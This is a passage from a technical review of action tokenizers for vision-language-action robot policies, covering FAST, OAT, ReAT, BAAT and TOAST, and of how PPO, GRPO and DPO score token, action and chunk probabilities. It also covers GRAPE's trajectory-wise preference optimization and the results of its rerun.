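| Normalized | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| DCT coefficients | 0.80, −0.22, −0.10, −0.02 | 0.20, 0, 0, 0 |
| Times 10 and rounded | 8, −2, −1, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

FAST flattens the result into one list, starting with each dimension's coefficient for the slowest wave: 8, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0. Pertsch and colleagues chose this order because predicting the overall shape first made their robots' behaviour more stable. But when Shirai and colleagues listed all of one dimension's coefficients before the next dimension's, their method did equally well on the full LIBERO data and better on a sixteenth of it.

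The last step is byte-pair encoding, a compression method that many language models use to build their vocabularies. It starts with single integers and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training data into a new token, until the vocabulary holds 1,024 tokens. If this produces tokens for "8, 2", "−2, 0, −1" and "0, 0, 0", the chunk takes three tokens instead of the eight that binning would need.

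Decoding reverses the steps. Byte-pair encoding is lossless, but rounding introduces error, so the sideways movements in the example decode to 11.0, 19.8, 25.2 and 24.0 mm. A scale larger than 10 would reduce the error but leave fewer zeros to compress.

FAST saves more tokens at higher control rates. For one second of motion, it reduced the average number of tokens from 35 to 20 in a dataset with 5 actions per second, and from 700 to 53 in the shirt-folding data. It used roughly 30 tokens per arm in most datasets, which suggests that the count depends more on the complexity of the motion than on the sampling rate. Without byte-pair encoding, policies did worse because the model also had to predict long runs of zeros, but they still beat binning because the transform had already concentrated the information in a few coefficients.

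Pertsch and colleagues also trained a FAST version of π0, a VLA that normally generates actions with a flow head. It matched the original with a fifth of the training GPU hours. It was slower on the robot, taking about 750 ms to generate a chunk, compared with 100 ms for the flow head, because every token needs a pass through the 2-billion-parameter language model. Some later models train on FAST tokens but use a flow head to generate the robot's movements.

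Decoding can also fail with FAST. Its tokens unpack into different numbers of coefficients, so a policy can generate a string that yields seven coefficients when the action chunk needs eight. *ReAT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in one test where a real robot using FAST stacked no buckets successfully in 20 trials. Shirai and colleagues discarded undecodable strings and tried again on the next camera image, which they rarely needed to do.

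### Codes with a learned structure

A learned tokenizer consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that turns a chunk of actions into a few tokens and a decoder that turns the tokens back into movements. Many different codes can reconstruct the same chunks equally well, and several papers from 2026 add requirements that make the codes more useful to a policy.

*OAT* (Ordered Action Tokenization) puts the most important information in the first tokens. Its encoder summarizes a chunk of 32 actions in eight slots, each holding four numbers. Rounding these numbers to 8, 5, 5 and 5 fixed levels gives 1,000 possible tokens per slot. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct the whole chunk from a random number of leading tokens, with the rest masked. The early tokens therefore encode the rough motion and the later ones its details, so the policy can stop after any number of tokens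 and still get a complete chunk.

On LIBERO, OAT's success rate rose from 11.7% with one token to 39.8% with two, 46.4% with four and 56.3% with all eight. Removing the random masking reduced it to 35.2%. Using eight tokens instead of 224 binned ones cut the time to generate a chunk from 517 to 27 ms. But a prefix can decode to a poor action. Zhan and colleagues found that OAT succeeded 24.1% of the time with six tokens and 51.0% with four, because it had been trained only on prefixes of one, two, four or eight tokens.

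Zhan and colleagues' own tokenizer, ReAT, uses each token to correct the remaining error. It starts with a draft of all zeros. The encoder turns the difference between the draft and the demonstration into one token, the decoder uses that token to revise the entire draft, and the cycle repeats up to eight times. The decoder also uses the current draft, so the same token can produce different corrections in different chunks. ReAT reached 71.2% on the ten long LIBERO tasks, and 60.2% when the encoder received the original chunk instead of the remaining error. Training ReAT without short prefixes barely changed its eight-token result (70.8%), so OAT's large gain from training with them may depend on the rest of OAT's design.

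BAAT gives similar motions similar codes. To measure similarity, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Aligned Action Tokenization for Robot Policy Learning*, use soft dynamic time warping, which compares two motions while allowing one to pause or run more slowly. In each training batch, they pick the most similar pairs of chunks and penalize the distance between the two chunks' rounded coordinates. The penalty raised policy success across the four main LIBERO suites from 70.2% to 79.0%, even though the tokens reproduced the demonstrations less accurately. When a robot replayed demonstrations that had been encoded and decoded, success fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. A penalty five times as strong reduced both rates to zero. The benefit seems to depend on training on many tasks together. With a separate policy for each suite, BAAT averaged 70.9%, below OAT's 75.2%.

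TOAST keeps FAST's transform and rounding but changes how the integers become tokens. The list in the example can also split into "8, 2", "−2, 0", "−1, 0" and "0, 0", which decodes to the same movement. FAST always uses one of these splits. TOAST picks one at random from up to 64 candidates each time a chunk comes up in training, so the model can't memorize a single split. With all the LIBERO data, random splitting made little difference (91.4% success against 90.9% with a fixed split). With a sixteenth of the data, it raised success from 36.0% to 42.8%, and on four real tasks from 35.0% to 50.8%. Shirai and colleagues trained each policy with three random seeds, which makes these gains more reliable than most in this literature.

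The next table gives LIBERO success rates in percent from the four papers, with all training data and every available token.

| Tokenizer | *OAT* | Zhan and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Shirai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 14.4 | 12.1 | 45.2 | 89.5 |
| FAST | 23.0 | 21.0 | 63.5 | 92.4 |
| OAT | 56.3 | 61.5 | 76.5 | not tested |
| ReAT | not tested | 71.2 | not tested | not tested |
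| BAAT | not tested | not tested | 79.0 | not tested |
| TOAST | not tested | not tested | not tested | 91.4 |

FAST's scores range from 21% to 92%. Shirai and colleagues used a large pretrained backbone and chunks of 10 actions, while *OAT* and Zhan and colleagues trained small policies on chunks of 32. These differences affect scores far more than the choice between two recent tokenizers does, so only comparisons within a column are very informative.

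### What makes a tokenizer work

In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing 22 learned tokenizers with the same small policy. Each learned tokenizer encodes a chunk of eight seven-number actions in eight tokens, whereas binning uses 56. On the Robomimic tasks, binning reached 67.7% success when the robot executed four actions before predicting again and 68.6% when it executed all eight. Excluding two designs that never succeeded, the learned tokenizers averaged 65.4% and 61.0%, respectively, and ranged from 45% to 85% with four actions. Shortening the code sevenfold therefore didn't improve control by itself, although good designs clearly beat binning.

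Many of the 56 tokens seem to be redundant. One policy predicted only the first eight binned tokens and filled in the other 48 from the most similar chunk in the training data. It still succeeded in 51.0% of trials when it executed four of the eight actions, but in only 28.1% when it executed all eight.

A tokenizer must reconstruct actions accurately, but the most accurate one isn't necessarily the best. In three of the five families of learned tokenizers, those with larger reconstruction errors tended to do better. Chen and colleagues also encoded and decoded action chunks from a continuous policy and executed the result. Success stayed fairly high with nearly all of the 63 tokenizers in this test. It varied much more when a policy had to predict the tokens itself, so most of the difference between tokenizers came from how hard their tokens were to predict.

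ProAct, a proposed training method, makes tokens easier to predict and wrong tokens less harmful. One part balances how quickly the encoder learns different features of the motion, which should keep more actions away from the boundaries between tokens. The other replaces some tokens with similar ones during training and teaches the decoder to reconstruct the original motion anyway. ProAct raised the Robomimic averages to 74.5% and 72.3%. For a small VLA on LIBERO, it raised the average over eight tokenizers from 26.2% to 48.1%. The researchers trained each configuration only once. Repeated training with a fixed tokenizer changed success on the hardest Robomimic task by up to 17 points, so the averages are much better evidence than any single comparison.

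### Credit for a single movement

The experiments above all train policies by imitation. Xia and colleagues tested their preference method on the FAST version of π0, but no experiment here measures how a tokenizer's structure affects a preference loss. The consequences below are therefore inferred from how the tokenizers work.

With binned tokens, particular tokens encode a gripper closing too early. In FAST, each coefficient affects all the time steps of its dimension. Lowering the second sideways coefficient in the example from −2 to −3 changes the four movements by −3.3, −1.4, +1.4 and +3.3 mm. Byte-pair encoding also combines dimensions, since the token "8, 2" sets the average movement both sideways and upward. In OAT and ReAT, a network decodes the tokens into the whole chunk, so any token can affect every joint at every time step.

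Suppose a person rejects a chunk only because its last sideways movement goes too far. DPO then lowers the probability of tokens that also produced the earlier, harmless movements. Giving each token its own weight, as *MuSC* does for text, can't fully solve this, because no token represents the last movement alone. The problem matters less when the person chooses between two quite different motions, since the judgement concerns the whole chunk.

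Ordered tokens partly ease the problem because they separate rough motion from detail, though they don't separate one joint or moment from another. If the preferred and rejected chunks have the same first four OAT tokens, the log-ratios of those tokens cancel, and DPO acts directly only on the later tokens, which encode the details. If the chunks instead take different routes around an obstacle, DPO would act from the first token that differs. *OAT*'s real-robot tests provide some evidence for this separation. With fewer than four tokens, the arm often came close to success but failed at the final precise step, such as putting a ball fully into a cup.

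ReAT allows a more direct check because it produces a complete draft after every token. A developer could decode the rejected chunk token by token, find where the fault first appears, and give that token more weight in the loss. That credit would apply to the token only when it follows the same earlier tokens, because it can affect a different draft differently.

### Small changes of motion, large changes of tokens

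With binning, a slightly longer movement usually changes one token to its neighbour or leaves it unchanged. With FAST, it can change several tokens. In the example, increasing the last sideways movement from 25 mm to 27.0 mm leaves the rounded coefficients the same, but at 27.1 mm the second sideways coefficient rounds to −3. If the vocabulary has no token for "−3, 0, −1", the tokenizer splits the rest of the list differently, perhaps into "−3, 0", "−1, 0" and "0, 0", so the extra 0.1 mm replaces every token except the first.

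A person comparing these two chunks could hardly see a difference, but DPO would treat their strings as largely different outputs and push their probabilities apart. One precaution would be to decode both chunks and discard the pair if the movements are nearly identical.

Among the learned designs, ReAT may be especially sensitive, because changing the first token changes the error that all the later tokens have to correct. The decoded motions can still be close together, because the later tokens compensate for the change. OAT computes all its slots before rounding them, so a change in one token doesn't force changes in the others.

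BAAT addresses the issue most directly, but only partly, because it gives similar motions nearby coordinates, not necessarily identical tokens. Its policy predicts each coordinate's level as a separate category, so the loss again doesn't depend on how close a wrong level is to the right one. ProAct's balanced training should also help by moving actions away from token boundaries. Chen and colleagues found that this training lowered the policy's loss on the correct tokens by 10 to 12%, which fits this explanation but doesn't show how often small movements change tokens.

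### Several strings for one action

If several token strings decode to the same action $a$, the probability of the action is the sum of their probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{t\,:\,\mathrm{decode}(t) = a} \pi(t \mid x).$$

The probability of any one string $t$ therefore understates the probability of the action it encodes. Suppose two strings encode the same motion, one with probability 0.20 and the other with 0.02. The robot performs the motion with probability 0.22, but a loss that scores only the first string uses 0.20.

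This gap alone doesn't harm DPO, which compares the trained policy with a reference policy. What matters is whether training changes the gap. For a string that decodes to $a$, the log-ratio has two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(t \mid a, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid a, x)}.$$

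The first part measures a change in behaviour, and the second measures a change in how the policy encodes the same behaviour. Suppose the motion above is labelled as rejected, and DPO training moves the probabilities of its two strings to 0.05 and 0.17. The robot still performs the motion 22% of the time, even though the first string's log-ratio of −1.39 looks like a large improvement.

How likely this is depends on how the model learned its tokens. Shirai and colleagues compared the usual string for a chunk with 63 alternatives that decode to the same movement. A policy trained on one fixed string had a much higher loss on the alternatives, so it probably assigns them little probability at first. TOAST almost removed this difference. That helps imitation but leaves the usual string with a smaller share of the action's total probability. If 64 strings were equally likely, the log-probability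 of each would be 4.16 below that of the action.

Developers could add up the probabilities of the most likely strings, which requires scoring each one, or choose a random string for every preference update, as TOAST does for imitation. PPO avoids the mismatch if it scores the exact string the policy generated, because that string is then the action. A single string can also be good enough for ranking. Zhao and colleagues scored each candidate chunk by one FAST-type string and still improved success, but they compared chunks under a fixed model, whereas DPO changes the probabilities it measures.

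OAT and ReAT use token strings of fixed length, so they don't have FAST's multiple ways of splitting the same list into tokens. Different strings can still decode to almost the same motion, but eight tokens with 1,000 options each allow $10^{24}$ strings, too many to search for these near-duplicates. ProAct may create more near-duplicates because it trains the decoder to produce the same motion from slightly different tokens.

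In BAAT, one token sequence can also produce several motions, because a diffusion decoder starts from random noise when it turns the tokens into movements. If one attempt succeeds and another fails with the same tokens in the same scene, their log-ratios are equal and cancel, so the pair provides no training signal for DPO even though the robot moved differently.

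## Whether to score a token, an action or a whole chunk

When a VLA outputs an action chunk as a sequence of tokens, developers can compare its new and old probabilities for each token, for each action or for the whole chunk. The choice affects which updates PPO clips and how heavily DPO weighs a long output.

### Three probabilities for one chunk

Zang and colleagues built all three options into RLinf-VLA, their framework for training VLAs with reinforcement learning. Let $o$ be the observation, $c$ a chunk of $C$ actions, $a_i$ its $i$-th action, and $d_{i,j}$ the $j$-th of that action's $M$ tokens. The probabilities are

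$$\begin{aligned}
\text{token:}\quad & \pi(d_{i,j} \mid o, \text{earlier tokens}), \\
\text{action:}\quad & \pi(a_i \mid o, a_{<i}) = \prod_{j=1}^{M} \pi(d_{i,j} \mid o, \text{earlier tokens}), \\
\text{chunk:}\quad & \pi(c \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{C} \pi(a_i \mid o, a_{<i}).
\end{aligned}$$

Scoring by action is possible only if each token belongs to one action, as with binning. FAST and OAT tokens describe the chunk as a whole, so they allow scoring only by token or by chunk.

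The level at which to compute the advantage is a separate choice. RLinf-VLA can add up the rewards within a chunk and give all its actions the same advantage, or give each action its own reward and advantage. It supports every combination of advantage and probability levels except per-action advantages with a chunk-level probability, because a chunk-level probability gives only one ratio of new to old probability, which can't be matched with eight different advantages.

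Neither option gives each token its own advantage. If a robot succeeds because it closed the gripper at the right moment, the six movement tokens in that action get the same advantage as the gripper token, even when PPO computes a separate ratio for each. The separate ratios limit how far each token's probability moves, but they don't show which token caused the success.

### How small changes multiply

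Suppose a chunk has eight actions of seven tokens each, and an update makes every token 2% more likely. PPO's upper limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, a common choice.

| Level | Tokens | Ratio after a 2% rise per token | Rise per token that reaches 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 1.02 | 20% |
| Action | 7 | 1.15 | 2.6% |
| Chunk | 56 | 3.03 | 0.33% |

If the advantage is positive, clipping at the chunk level removes the gradient from all 56 tokens, because $1.02^{56} \approx 3.03$ exceeds the limit of 1.2. At the token or action level, every ratio stays within the limit, so all the tokens keep their gradients. Chunk-level clipping also removes all 56 gradients if one token becomes 30% more likely and the others don't change, because the chunk ratio is then 1.3. Token-level clipping removes only that token's gradient.

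A uniform rise is close to the worst case because, in practice, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so their changes partly cancel. If the 56 log-ratios were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The chunk ratio would then exceed 1.2 only about 11% of the time.

The level also matters little until the policy has moved away from the one that collected the data. At the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so the three levels give gradients in the same direction if all the tokens share one advantage. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that training OpenVLA on each batch more than once brought no benefit, so they used a single pass, which helps keep the ratios near 1. The level can matter more in systems that train on older data.

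### The case for token ratios

In *AcceRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots keep collecting data while the policy changes, so some of the data comes from an outdated policy. The paper uses token ratios. It argues that the probability of a whole chunk can become extremely small and that its ratio then fluctuates wildly, which triggers clipping and stalls training. The real difficulty is that changes in log-probability add up over 56 tokens. The small probability itself can be handled, because software can subtract log-probabilities without forming the product.

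Instead of PPO's hard limit, Lu and colleagues multiply each update by a weight that falls smoothly as the ratio $\rho$ moves away from 1:

$$\omega = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\log \rho}{\sigma}\right)^2\right).$$

With their setting of $\sigma = 0.2$, a token ratio of 1.02 gets a weight of 0.995. A chunk ratio of 3.03 would get about 0.0000002, so a soft limit doesn't solve the problem with chunk-level ratios. The system scored 98.8% to 100% on the four main LIBERO suites, but comparisons between whole systems can't show how much the token ratios contributed.

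*RefineFly* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by training a VLA to fly a drone to an object described in words. Each action has three control tokens and sometimes a fourth for landing. The paper compares PPO with one ratio per token against PPO with one ratio for the complete action (the "sequence level" in the paper). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test flights | Before reinforcement learning | One ratio per action | One ratio per token |
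|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 47.96 | 41.96 | 48.17 |
| New maps | 37.58 | 37.79 | 42.90 |
| New objects | 56.60 | 48.81 | 56.44 |

Token-level ratios scored 5.1 to 7.6 points higher than action-level ratios. The three tests covered 3,005 flights, so luck during testing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But each method had only one training run. In two of the tests, the gap came from the action-level policy getting worse, while the token-level policy stayed within about 0.2 points of the original model.

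Multiplying small changes is also a weak explanation here, because a 2% rise in the probability of each of four tokens gives an action ratio of only 1.08. Wang and colleagues suggest that one token's change can trigger clipping for the others, which is possible even in short actions. The scale of the loss may matter too. Their token-level loss averages over the tokens in an action. If the action-level version lacked a similar adjustment, its policy gradient would be three or four times as large at the start of an update, which would change its weight relative to the other losses.

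Action-level ratios can also work well. Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA with PPO on a simulated pick-and-place task, computing one ratio per action from the product of its token probabilities. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so they never had to multiply 56 token probabilities. PPO improved the policy consistently across two random seeds. Their main runs took about 42 hours on one A100 GPU.

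Zang and colleagues compared levels for computing the advantage, not the ratio. Their PPO value function produced either one value for a whole chunk or one for each of its eight actions. Using one value per action led to higher success on a ManiSkill task and on LIBERO-Goal.

Some of that benefit may come from discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. An algorithm that treats eight actions as one step applies the discount an eighth as often. When Zang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for both versions, chunk-level training did much worse than action-level training, but with a factor of 0.904 for the chunk it did about as well. The printed conversion rule doesn't give 0.904, because it takes the eighth root of 0.99, which is 0.999. Applying a discount of 0.99 eight times doesn't give 0.904 either, but 0.923. The experiment still shows that comparing chunk-level and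 action-level training can mislead if both use the same discount factor.

### What a token ratio leaves out

The ratio in PPO corrects for the old policy having collected the data. Suppose an action has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the old policy and 0.6 under the new one. The old policy chooses this action 25 times in 100 and the new one 36 times, so each recorded example should count 1.44 times. Token-level ratios instead weight each token by 1.2, which is less than the correct weight for the whole action.

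Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) work out this trade-off for language models in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. A single token's ratio leaves out how likely the new policy was to write the earlier tokens, so it gives a gradient that is biased but has low variance. Multiplying the ratios over the whole sequence removes the bias but has much higher variance. They propose multiplying the ratios only up to the current token, since the ratios of later tokens add noise without reducing bias.

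In the 2% example, this cumulative ratio passes 1.2 at the tenth token. A fixed limit would therefore cut off late tokens much more often than early ones, so Zhang and colleagues widen the limit on the log-ratio in proportion to the square root of the token's position. A limit of 1.2 at the first token grows to 3.9 by the 56th, which is above the example's chunk ratio of 3.03. On mathematics problems, their method scored higher on average than two other algorithms, with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters.

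This bias alone does not rule out token ratios, because ordinary PPO makes a similar approximation in robotics. PPO corrects the probability of the current action but not the probability of reaching the current state. Token-level PPO treats each token as a separate step and likewise does not correct the probability of the earlier tokens.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue for the sequence level on different grounds. They hold that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward, and a language model usually gets one reward for a complete answer. Their algorithm, GSPO, gives all the tokens in an answer the same ratio, the geometric mean of their individual ratios:

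$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/T}.$$

For the example chunk, $s$ is 1.02 rather than 3.03. But GSPO's clipping limits are much tighter, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the GRPO baseline. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster with the same computation, so losing gradients to clipping is not always harmful. This weakens one argument for token ratios.

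Some of GSPO's advantage may not carry over to VLAs. Zheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks active for the same answer had changed, which made token ratios change sharply. OpenVLA's Llama 2 backbone has no such routing.

GSPO's limits don't transfer directly either. An upper limit of 1.0004 on the geometric mean lets the probability of a 1,000-token answer rise by 49%, but the probability of a 56-token chunk can rise by only 2.3%. Matching the unit being scored to the unit being rewarded doesn't necessarily favour the chunk, because a robot often gets one reward for a whole attempt, which may take dozens of chunks.

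Other language-model research looks for a level between the token and the whole sequence. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines token and sequence ratios, and *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a long answer as one unit. With binned tokens, a robot action is a natural intermediate unit because its boundaries are fixed and it corresponds to one movement.

### Long outputs in DPO

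Standard DPO always scores the whole output, because its log-ratio sums over all the output's tokens. DPO doesn't clip this sum, and a longer output adds more terms to it.

Suppose training makes every token of a preferred output 2% more likely and every token of a rejected output 2% less likely. With $\beta = 1$, each pair of tokens adds 0.04 to DPO's margin. The margin is therefore 0.28 for a single seven-token action and 2.24 for a 56-token chunk, even though each token's probability changed by the same percentage in both cases.

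Longer sequences add more terms to the gradient, but they also make a pair's weight fall faster during training. At the start, every pair has a weight of one half, but the gradient for a chunk has eight times as many token terms, so chunks can dominate a batch that also contains single actions. After the 2% change, the weight is 0.43 for the action pair but only 0.10 for the chunk pair. The chunk preference is then nearly satisfied under the loss, even though each token has changed only slightly. TPO applies DPO to whole trajectories, so its sum covers every action in an attempt.

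Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, reduce the effect for language models that use software tools. They replace $\beta$ with

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)}},$$

where $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected actions. In the example, the scaled margins are 0.11 and 0.30, so the longer output has 2.8 times the margin instead of eight times.

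Dividing by the square root of the length suits token changes that are mostly independent noise, because the typical size of their sum grows at the same rate. Dividing by the full length would give both examples the same margin, but it would also discount long outputs whose tokens all provide real evidence for the preference.

Dividing both log-ratios by the longer output's length preserves part of DPO's derivation. Both sides of a pair have the same $\beta$, so the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ still cancels. It would not cancel if each log-ratio were divided by its own output's length and the lengths differed. However, $\beta$ still varies between pairs whose longer outputs differ in length, so the dataset as a whole no longer corresponds to a single penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

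Binned chunks of a fixed size are all equally long, so length scaling is the same as choosing a smaller $\beta$. Length scaling makes a difference for FAST, whose chunks vary in length, and for trajectories that end at different times. Chen and Yuille report large gains on tool-use benchmarks for their complete method, but those gains can't be attributed to the scaling alone.

Evidence on length normalization in robot training comes from GRPO. Zang and colleagues divided each attempt's loss by its number of valid time steps so that long attempts would not dominate. This substantially improved success on LIBERO-Goal but had no clear benefit on ManiSkill.

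### Reinforcement learning works on action tokens

VLAs have learned through action tokens despite these difficulties. Zang and colleagues trained their LIBERO model using GRPO with a reward for success, and it reached 98.11% across 130 tasks. The size of the improvement is less certain, because their results table lists the starting model at 42.09%, while the training curve begins at about 73%.

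The ManiSkill results are more informative about new situations. On tests with unfamiliar visual conditions, instructions or starting positions, PPO raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 39.10% to 81.93%. There is much less evidence from real robots. In a drawer-closing test, the policy succeeded in eight of ten attempts both before and after reinforcement learning in simulation, though its movements became more direct.

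SimpleVLA-RL uses GRPO, and Lu and colleagues list its LIBERO scores as 99.4% on Spatial, 99.8% on Object, 99.2% on Goal and 98.5% on Long, where the supervised model in the same comparison scored 90.7%. VLA-RL uses PPO, and Zang and colleagues say it generalizes better to unseen objects and environments than supervised fine-tuning does.

Success rewards may not be enough for harder tasks, even for models that score highly on LIBERO. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applied SimpleVLA-RL's method to two VLAs with flow heads. The models reached 92.4% and 94.0% on LIBERO-Long, but only 41.5% and 41.9% on long kitchen tasks, about three points better than supervised fine-tuning alone. Adding rewards for completed subtasks raised the kitchen scores to 49.1% and 45.8%. These models don't use action tokens, so the experiment is better evidence about sparse rewards than about token probabilities.

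PPO and GRPO can improve a robot's behaviour by changing the same token probabilities as DPO, even though those probabilities don't measure motion error. But PPO and GRPO also collect new attempts as the policy changes. If bins 140 and 141 work equally well, repeated attempts will tend to give them similar average advantages, which counteracts an accidental dip in bin 141's probability. DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs lacks this correction because it collects no new attempts.

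That correction takes many attempts. Zang and colleagues' LIBERO settings imply 4,096 simulated attempts per training round, in groups of eight that share a starting scene. A person comparing robot videos could not give feedback that quickly.

Liu and colleagues compared the algorithms on OpenVLA's action tokens, and PPO outperformed both DPO and GRPO. Since PPO succeeded with the same tokens, binning alone can't explain DPO's poor result. They used a version of DPO called TPO and trained it on previously collected trajectories, with preferences inferred from a sparse reward. They suggest that it did poorly because the reward gave little basis for ranking trajectories and the recorded data differed from what the robot encountered during execution. GRPO did worse than PPO even when all attempts in a group began from the same state, so the problem wasn't limited to preference losses. Training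 DPO on new pairs from the current policy, with matched starting scenes, would show more clearly whether the loss itself is at fault.

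## Collecting preferred and rejected actions on a robot

DPO needs two outputs from the same context, but a robot changes its surroundings as it acts, so developers can rarely see what two different actions would have done from the same state. They can instead compare whole attempts at a task, or label individual actions as good or bad without pairing them.

### Why attempts drift apart

If a robot closes its gripper 5 mm too far to the left and knocks a cup over, someone has to return the cup and the arm to their exact earlier positions before the robot can try a better action from the same state. Any small error changes the camera image that the model responds to. Xia and colleagues call this problem irreversible interaction. A simulator can save and restore its state exactly, but then the pair of preferred and rejected actions shows only what happens in the simulator.

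Comparing two attempts from the start of a task is easier than from partway through, since someone has to reset the scene between attempts anyway. But the attempts can soon diverge. If the first actions differ by 2 mm, the second actions respond to different images, and a few seconds later the robot may be lifting the cup in one attempt while still reaching for it in the other. The thirtieth actions then belong to different situations, so comparing them directly is of little use to a developer.

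### Trajectory-wise preference optimization

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, avoid the need for single-action pairs by applying DPO to complete attempts. Later papers on VLAs use their method as a baseline. Its loss, trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO), starts from the same penalized objective as DPO. A trajectory $\zeta$, the full series of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ in one attempt, takes the place of the answer, and the instruction $q$ takes the place of the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

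$$r(\zeta, q) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\zeta \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta \mid q)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The probability of a trajectory depends on the policy's choices and on how the world responds to them. For a given action, the world responds in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its part cancels from the ratio and only the action probabilities remain:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta \mid q)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t, q)}.$$

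Writing $\ell_\theta(\zeta)$ for this sum, the loss for a preferred trajectory $\zeta_w$ and a rejected one $\zeta_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_\theta(\zeta_w) - \beta\, \ell_\theta(\zeta_l)\big).$$

The constant $Z$ cancels only if both trajectories have the same instruction and starting state, and Zhang and colleagues assume they do. Their notation, $Z(\zeta)$, implies that the constant depends on the trajectory, in which case it would not cancel.

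TPO raises the probability of every action in the preferred attempt and lowers the probability of every action in the rejected one. If a robot does everything right until it drops the cup, its good early actions also become less likely. This effect is smaller when the preferred attempt contains similar early actions, because the two updates partly cancel through the network's shared weights.

### How GRAPE ranks attempts

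Since people need a long time to compare robot trajectories, GRAPE ranks them automatically. The current policy makes five attempts at each task, and TPO trains on the best and the worst. With the published weights, the score of an attempt is

$$R = 0.01\, \log \pi(\zeta \mid q) + 0.01\, R_{\mathrm{ext}} + 2\, I_{\mathrm{success}}.$$

The first term uses the log-probability that the policy gives to the attempt. The middle term, $R_{\mathrm{ext}}$, measures how well the robot performed each stage, such as grasping, moving and placing. A vision-language model splits the task into these stages, other vision models locate important points on the objects, and GPT-4o writes cost functions for each stage that penalize, for example, collisions or a long path. Costs below a chosen threshold don't count. $R_{\mathrm{ext}}$ is the exponential of minus the total cost, so it equals 1 when the total cost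 is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the cost grows. The last term adds two points if the robot completed the task.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weights to make the three terms contribute comparably, but in the printed formula they don't. The stage term can add at most 0.01 points, while the log-probability term subtracts 2.1 points for an attempt with 50 seven-token actions and an average log-probability of −0.6 per token (−210 in total). The log-probability term also favours short attempts, because each further action subtracts a little more.

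The stage costs nevertheless had a large effect in their ablation, so the software probably scaled them differently. The table gives average success rates on Simpler-Env, a set of simulated tasks meant to resemble real-robot tests.

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 29.5 |
| TPO, random success paired with random failure | 34.6 |
| TPO, score without the success term | 34.4 |
| TPO, score without the stage costs | 36.8 |
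| TPO, score without the policy's own log-probability | 38.6 |
| TPO, full score | 43.1 |

Training on random pairs of a success and a failure gained 5 points over SFT. Choosing the pairs by the full score gained another 8.5 points, so the choice of pairs mattered at least as much as having them. Two more rounds of collecting attempts and training on them brought the average only to 44.9%.

Ranking by cost also lets developers train for goals other than success. Zhang and colleagues obtained a policy with 44% fewer collisions by lowering the threshold for collision costs, and another that needed 11% fewer steps by lowering the threshold for path costs.

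### GRAPE's results and a rerun

For the real-robot test, Zhang and colleagues let an OpenVLA model attempt 15 tasks five times each and kept 30 of the 75 trajectories, or one pair per task. They then tested the trained policy ten times on each of 28 tasks, many of which involved unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or instructions. The trained policy's success rate averaged 52.3% across the test categories, compared with 33.3% for the SFT model.

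GRAPE succeeded in 146 of 280 attempts and the SFT model in 95. GRAPE did better on 22 of the 28 tasks and worse on three, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck during testing. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the preference loss and how much from the extra robot data. Fine-tuning the SFT model on the 15 preferred trajectories alone would show how much the rejected ones contribute. On LIBERO, the average gain over OpenVLA was about 2.7 points.

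In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reran GRAPE on four Simpler-Env tasks also used in the original paper, with 300 test attempts per setting. GRAPE raised OpenVLA's success rate from 41.7% to 43.9%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported a rise from 28% to 43% on these tasks. The final scores nearly agree, so much of the difference in improvement comes from the rerun's stronger SFT model. GRAPE may help most when imitation learning leaves obvious room for improvement.

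With π0.5, a VLA with a flow head, GRAPE reduced success from 57.1% to 53.6%. A flow head doesn't provide the exact log-probabilities that TPO needs, so the head, rather than the choice of pairs, may have caused the drop. In the same rerun, PPO brought OpenVLA to 92.5%, far above either version of TPO in the paper. PPO could keep collecting new simulated attempts, which is harder on a real robot.

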